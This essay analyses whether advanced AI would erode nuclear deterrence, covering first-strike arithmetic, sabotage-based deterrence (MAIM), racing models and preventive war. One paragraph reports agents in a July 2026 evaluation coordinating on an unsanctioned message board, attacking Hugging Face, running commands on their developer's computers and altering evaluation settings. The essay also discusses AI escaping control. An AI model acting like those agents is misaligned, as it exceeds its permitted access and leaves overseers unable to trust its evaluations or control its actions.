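So AI may be able to do much of the engineering well before the mid-2030s, when Pimpale sets his scenario. Launching the satellites and building the interceptors would still take time, which he estimates at two to five years once a state has a large enough lead in AI. The rival would try to develop countermeasures during those years, but he expects the leader's better AI to answer each one faster than the rival can produce it. However, a rival only a few months behind would, for most of that period, have AI at least as good as the leader started with. Pimpale accepts that countermeasures can work when the gap is small, but expects the gap to widen as AI speeds up AI research.

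### Three hundred weapons

A hypothetical example shows why combining a strike with a defense matters. Suppose a state has 300 nuclear weapons and an attack has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. On average, three survive, and the chance that none survives is 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5 percent. To have a 95 percent chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need about a 99.983 percent chance of destroying each one.

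If a missile defense also stops 90 percent of the surviving weapons, each weapon has a one in a thousand chance of surviving and getting through. The chance that none of the 300 arrives is then 0.999<sup>300</sup>, or about 74 percent.

| Chance of destroying each weapon | Share of survivors stopped | Average number arriving | Chance that none arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| No strike | 90% | 30 | Almost zero |
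| 99% | None | 3 | 5% |
| 99% | 90% | 0.3 | 74% |
| 99% | 98.3% | 0.05 | 95% |
| 99.983% | None | 0.05 | 95% |

Pimpale is right that two imperfect systems can do much more together than either can alone. But the attacker would still face about a one-in-four chance of losing at least one city.

In reality, the outcomes would not be independent. Winter-Levy says one submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing it would leave all of them intact. Correlation can also help the attacker. If all 300 weapons survived or were destroyed together, a 99 percent chance of destroying each would also be a 99 percent chance of destroying them all, with a 1 percent chance that all 300 survived. Suppose instead that there is a 5 percent chance of some hidden mistake, such as AI mistaking the decoys for real weapons, which leaves half the weapons intact. The defense would then face 150 missiles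 and let through 15, provided it didn't run out of interceptors. Unless the attacker found the mistake, its chance of complete success could not exceed 95 percent, however well everything else worked.

Even a large missile defense might well run out of interceptors. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online essay, estimates that reliably destroying one North Korean Hwasong-18 soon after launch would take more than 1,600 interceptors in orbit, because most would be over the wrong part of the planet. At that rate, Pimpale's 100,000 interceptors could handle about 62 such missiles launched together from one area, or fewer of a faster type. That would be plenty if three missiles survived the first strike, but not if 150 did. The attacker also couldn't measure the chance of a hidden mistake beforehand because, as Fearon argues, nobody can rehearse the whole operation.

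The number of nuclear weapons a government would accept landing on its country is a political question. According to Winter-Levy, most academics think destroying 90 percent of a rival's weapons means little, because the other 10 percent would still be devastating, while American policy has long tried to limit the damage. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed him and Lalwani, thought an attack with five weapons was extremely different from one with 300. Glaser thinks it would take tens of weapons to bring down a society, so five would not be enough. The two states would no longer be mutually vulnerable in the strict sense, but the prospect of losing five cities could still deter an attack.

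### How much time would the defender have?

As an illustration, not a forecast, Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing progress ten times faster. By 2040 the field would have made a century's worth of progress at the old rate. The United States plans to build 12 Columbia-class missile submarines, and before the last one first deployed, the science would be 50 years beyond the level otherwise expected when that submarine retires. AI is beginning to show promise in the search for superconductors that work at higher temperatures, which could make very sensitive magnetic detectors practical at sea. But in February 2026 Pruet and colleagues knew of no confirmed breakthrough. A navy could also respond without replacing its submarines, for example by changing where they patrol.

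Winter-Levy compares how fast progress in AI becomes a military advantage with how fast the threatened state adapts. If the advantage comes faster, the state faces a window of vulnerability until its countermeasures catch up. The state might not know it is vulnerable. It would see an enemy filling the ocean with sensors or building thousands of interceptors, but it might not learn that better software had begun to find its submarines in data the enemy already collected.

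*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that nuclear weapons mostly give a state time, which is useful only if the state has AI of its own. On this view, the United States probably could not overcome China's deterrent, because China could use its own AI to strengthen its forces. Russia has almost no ability to compete in AI, so a richer rival might outgrow it until Russia collapsed politically, as the Soviet Union did. The smaller nuclear powers would be even easier to disarm or pressure. The Soviet comparison is a poor guide to disarmament, though, because the Soviet arsenal survived the breakup and Russia kept the ability to retaliate.

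Leaders might not strike first even if they saw a brief chance to succeed. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system that claimed to know with complete certainty where every Chinese nuclear weapon was, and then risk the country's survival by acting on that claim. Winter-Levy adds that American leaders did not attack the Soviet Union when only the United States had nuclear weapons, partly because they didn't want to start another war and doubted that the public would tolerate it. But Lalwani concedes that leaders could decide differently if AI capabilities advanced very quickly.

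These doubts make a surprise attack in peacetime unlikely, and Fearon also considers one improbable. He worries more about a severe crisis, in which each side fears that the other is about to strike. A leader who thinks the only alternative is waiting to be attacked might accept odds that would be unthinkable in peacetime. Some defensive measures would add to the danger. Winter-Levy warns that letting lower-ranking officers order a launch could preserve the ability to retaliate after an attack on the command network, but would make an accidental war more likely.

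## Would AGI create a mutual vulnerability of its own?

Fearon expects nuclear retaliation to remain possible after superintelligence, but Jervis's reasoning might apply to AGI even if Fearon is wrong. Jervis thought restraint came from exposure to a disaster that neither side could prevent, and competition over superintelligence could expose every competitor to a new one. Some writers think of this disaster as sabotage by a rival, while others think of it as an AI that escapes everyone's control, including its developer's.

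### Deterrence by sabotage

The best-known proposal is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes it as a regime in which any state that bids for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. A state that built superintelligence could use it to dominate the others, or could lose control of it, in which case the AI itself could threaten them. Rivals have reason to stop the project in both cases, and Hendrycks and colleagues think they could, because AI projects are much easier to wreck than to protect.

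Hendrycks and colleagues imagine the rivals taking increasingly drastic actions. Spies begin by reading the developer's messages. Insiders or hackers then quietly corrupt the training data or make chips fail more often, so that the finished model performs poorly. Training runs are unpredictable enough that the developer might not suspect an attack. The precedent for this stage is Stuxnet, the malware used against Iran's nuclear enrichment program. If covert sabotage fails, the rivals can openly attack cooling systems and power plants through computer networks, then fire missiles at data centers, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. A state could bury its data centers, but Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that construction would take three to five times as long and push total spending to several hundred billion dollars. A rival could also sabotage the site before it opened.

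In "Superintelligence Strategy", Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang say they believe Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) already describes relations between the AI superpowers, and that it adds to mutual nuclear vulnerability without replacing it. To keep it stable, they want both sides to understand the escalation ladder, put data centers far from cities and allow inspections. They also want a mutual understanding that neither side will fortify its data centers, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defenses in 1972. They want the standoff to postpone superintelligence while states work out how to verify each other's behavior, and don't expect it to last for decades.

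### Sabotage has to come first

In Jervis's theory, a state retaliates after it has been attacked, so it doesn't need to predict the attack, and a nuclear explosion is easy to detect. A state that wants to sabotage a rival's AGI project has to act before the project succeeds, because afterward the rival may have an AI good enough to block the sabotage. The threat of sabotage therefore works only if intelligence agencies can tell how close the rival is to AGI, and only while AI projects remain vulnerable.

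The penalty is also much smaller than in nuclear war, which would destroy a society. Sabotage would cost a developer money and delay its work, so a government might take the risk and try again if it failed. The threat of sabotage in return would not necessarily protect the state leading the race, either. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, the RAND researcher Karl Mueller (not John Mueller, who debated Jervis) suggests that the state losing the race might welcome such an exchange, like a chess player giving up a rook to take a queen.

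Michael Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* summarizes objections to MAIM that he and two RAND colleagues had raised earlier. Neither the United States nor China can hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Neither is likely to know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious point at which to attack. A state that expects an attack also has a reason to hurry, since reaching superintelligence first would let it prevent one. Mazarr thinks MAIM inverts the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to gain by striking first, because it would keep both sides permanently ready to strike first.

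The objection about hundreds of targets is the weakest of these, because Hendrycks and colleagues would rely mainly on hacking and consider missile strikes probably unnecessary. The lack of a clear threshold is a more serious problem. Even with access to Anthropic's unpublished evidence, METR could give only a wide range for how much faster the company was improving its models. A foreign intelligence agency would have to reach a firmer conclusion without the company's help.

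Oscar Delaney's review of the debate, *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, draws on Hendrycks and Adam Khoja's later response to their critics and offers two answers to the threshold problem. First, an unclear line can still deter. Russia doesn't know exactly what one of its jets would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, and this probably makes it more careful. Second, sabotage can show where the line is, because China could start with cyberattacks and leave time to negotiate before anyone fired a missile. These are good answers to the complaint that nobody has drawn a line. They help less with seeing when a rival is about to cross it, which is harder with AI than with a jet that NATO can track on radar.

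Delaney puts the chance that MAIM will slow AI development by at least six months at about 25 percent. He treats the United States as the leader and multiplies three estimates:

- a 70 percent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence
- a 60 percent chance that China will then carry out sabotage serious enough to cause such a delay
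- a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war.

The first estimate depends on how confident China's leaders are that they could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. If they were confident, they would have less to fear from American superintelligence and less reason to risk a war by sabotaging it.

Nuclear weapons also limit how far sabotage can go. Mueller expects them to discourage large attacks on AI infrastructure, but not subtle ones that fall well short of provoking a nuclear response. He adds that attacks small enough to hide may also do less damage. The sabotage a government dares to carry out might therefore not stop its rival for long.

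### Restraint and resilience

Mazarr's alternative, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, would begin with the United States and China formally promising not to attack each other's AI programs. Each country would watch the other's progress closely and invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind. Above all, each would make itself harder to disrupt by dispersing and hiding parts of its AI infrastructure, improving cybersecurity and preparing society to recover from disasters. The aim is to ensure that nobody could get away with an attack. Mazarr considers this closer to a Cold War second strike than a standing threat of sabotage is.

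He assumes that superintelligence will arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields, so that no single moment would let one country dominate. He also reports that Chinese experts don't currently seem to expect such a moment. If he is right, there is little need for sabotage. But if AI research speeds up as sharply as Lifland's group forecasts, resilience could be dangerous, because the measures that protect a data center from an unprovoked attack would also protect a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues want data centers left exposed for this reason. Mueller regards the conflict as unavoidable, since a state cannot make itself as safe as possible and also stay vulnerable enough to reassure its rival. Mazarr concedes that the two countries don't trust each other enough to rely on promises alone.

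### The suicide region

Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, uses a mathematical model to argue that even the prospect of global catastrophe would not stop states from racing. For comparison, Tan first works out when a nuclear first strike would pay. The attacker gains V with probability p, suffers a loss D with probability 1 − p, and pays I either way. The smallest gain that would justify the strike is therefore:

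V* = (I + (1 − p)D) / p

Here p is the chance of destroying the enemy's arsenal before it can retaliate, D is the damage from nuclear war and I is the investment the attack requires. Suppose I is 10 and D is 1,000. The prize must be worth 1,020 to justify an attack with a 50 percent chance of success, but only about 20 if the chance is 99 percent, which is why a secure second strike matters so much.

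In the AGI race, p is the chance that the AI does what its developer intends, and D is the cost of a global catastrophe if it does not. The winner takes the whole prize, but a catastrophe hits both states equally, whichever built the AI. D therefore cancels out when a state compares winning with losing, and the state will race for any prize worth more than I/p.

| Chance of success | Gain needed for a nuclear first strike | Gain needed to race for AGI |
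|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,020 | 20 |
| 90% | about 122 | about 11 |
| 99% | about 20 | about 10 |

If nobody else were competing, the nuclear formula would also give the prize value at which building AGI became worthwhile. At 90 percent, a state would therefore race for a prize of 50 even though it expected to end up worse off than if nobody had built AGI. Tan calls the range of values where this happens the suicide region. A state that thinks it is more careful than its rival has an even stronger incentive to race. If it gives its own AI a 90 percent chance of being safe and the rival's 80 percent, it would race in this example even for a worthless prize, to keep the rival from going first.

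Tan concludes that the AGI race has no equivalent of a second strike, because the winner would dominate in every field and the loser would keep nothing. This conclusion assumes the decisive advantage that Aschenbrenner predicts and Fearon doubts. A loser with working nuclear weapons would at least keep its territory and its government. In the model, the incentive to race disappears if the loser gets half the prize, but a smaller share weakens it much less. If the loser gets a quarter, the threshold at 90 percent only doubles, to about 22.

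The gap between the two columns also depends on how Tan treats waiting. Tan assumes that a state gets peace if it decides against a nuclear strike, but that if it decides against building AGI, its rival will build it and run the same risk. If each state could count on the other to wait, D would no longer cancel out, and the two columns would be identical.

### A danger that no rival controls

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think states could come to rely on each other in this way. They accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage. An AI able to defeat every army in the world could also overpower the state that built it. Such an advantage would probably also require extremely fast progress, leaving little time to develop ways to control the AI. They take no position on how likely loss of control is, but they argue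 that a state that understood the danger would prefer that nobody build superintelligence, and would race only if it expected others to. This is a trust dilemma, for which they cite Jervis's 1978 article *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. They think inspections could provide the necessary trust.

One of their examples shows how much trust that would take. In it, the United States believes that if it builds superintelligence, it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of it, which would threaten human survival. It also sees a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States does not, and considers that outcome just as bad. The United States therefore goes ahead. Waiting would become the better choice only if inspections brought the chance of China building superintelligence below 10 percent.

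Nuclear retaliation gives leaders a much clearer reason for restraint than the risk of losing control of a superintelligence. By the time Jervis wrote, nobody doubted that nuclear weapons could destroy cities, but experts still disagree about whether superintelligence would escape control. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite a 2023 survey in which 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043. They expect many policymakers to dismiss the danger as science fiction. Even leaders who believe in it might accept it. Hendrycks and colleagues recount that before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. They fear that governments afraid of losing an AI race would tolerate a risk of 10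 percent or more.

The danger of losing control of AI doesn't have to be certain to restrain states. Jervis himself relied on the risk that a small clash would escalate by accident, which nobody fully controlled. But the Soviet Union could reduce that risk by backing down over Cuba, whereas a state that stops building superintelligence is still exposed to everyone else's. China also can't threaten to make an American AI escape control, or promise to prevent it in return for American restraint. The danger gives both governments a good reason to make an agreement, but it gives neither a way to punish the other for breaking one.

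The danger became harder to dismiss in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI said, in a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026), that five agents also ran commands on the company's own research computers and changed evaluation settings. These agents were nowhere near able to overpower a state, and their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. But they did tamper with their own developer's systems, which is a small version of what Katzke and Futerman fear.

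Tan predicts that warning shots like this will not slow the race as long as competitors expect the winner to take everything. American policy gives that prediction some support. Rendall and colleagues note that the Trump administration has opposed AI regulation partly by arguing that it would make the country fall behind its competitors. They doubt that China is racing toward superintelligence, at least openly, but think it may feel compelled to start if it believes the United States is doing so.

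### Attacking out of fear

A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from gaining a future advantage. Mueller argues that whether one happens depends less on what AGI can do than on what leaders believe it can do. Even if no AI could ever find all of China's nuclear weapons, Chinese leaders who believed that an American AI was about to do so might attack while they were still sure their own weapons worked. Mueller compares this possible state of mind to the desperation that led Japan's leaders to start a disastrous war in 1941. He advises the leading country not to exaggerate AGI's military potential, though he admits that AI companies seeking investment have strong incentives to do so. Katzke and Futerman likewise think that American calls for military superiority through AI give China and Russia clear reason to worry.

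There are also reasons to think such an attack unlikely. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. The precedents Hendrycks and colleagues cite are not very alarming either. Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and American officials considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s, but the United States did neither. Mueller adds that China might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first and then copy them, in which case it would rather spy on American labs than destroy them. But Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States did risk nuclear war over Cuba, and a government might do so again rather than let a rival gain a decisive advantage.

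In her own chapter, Sarah Kreps argues that a faster race could be safer, provided governments can follow each other's progress. She thinks the most dangerous time is the period before AGI, when nobody knows what anyone else has. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty contributed to repeated crises between the superpowers. Published test results and visible computing clusters would reduce that uncertainty, and AGI itself might help leaders foresee how a rival would interpret their actions. Kreps assumed that AGI was 15 to 30 years away. If the forecasts of AGI in 2027 are right, the dangerous period will be much shorter than she expected.

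But speed may reduce the openness she wants. Rendall and colleagues expect racing to encourage secrecy, and Miles Brundage, in another chapter of the same volume, expects competitors to cut corners on safety. Openness also wouldn't calm a government that learned its rival was pulling ahead. Rendall and colleagues think a preventive war would be especially likely if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself at explosive speed. Tan expects reliable monitoring to keep things calm while both states are far from AGI. Near the end of the race, however, a state that could see it was about to lose might rush out an unsafe AI of its own.
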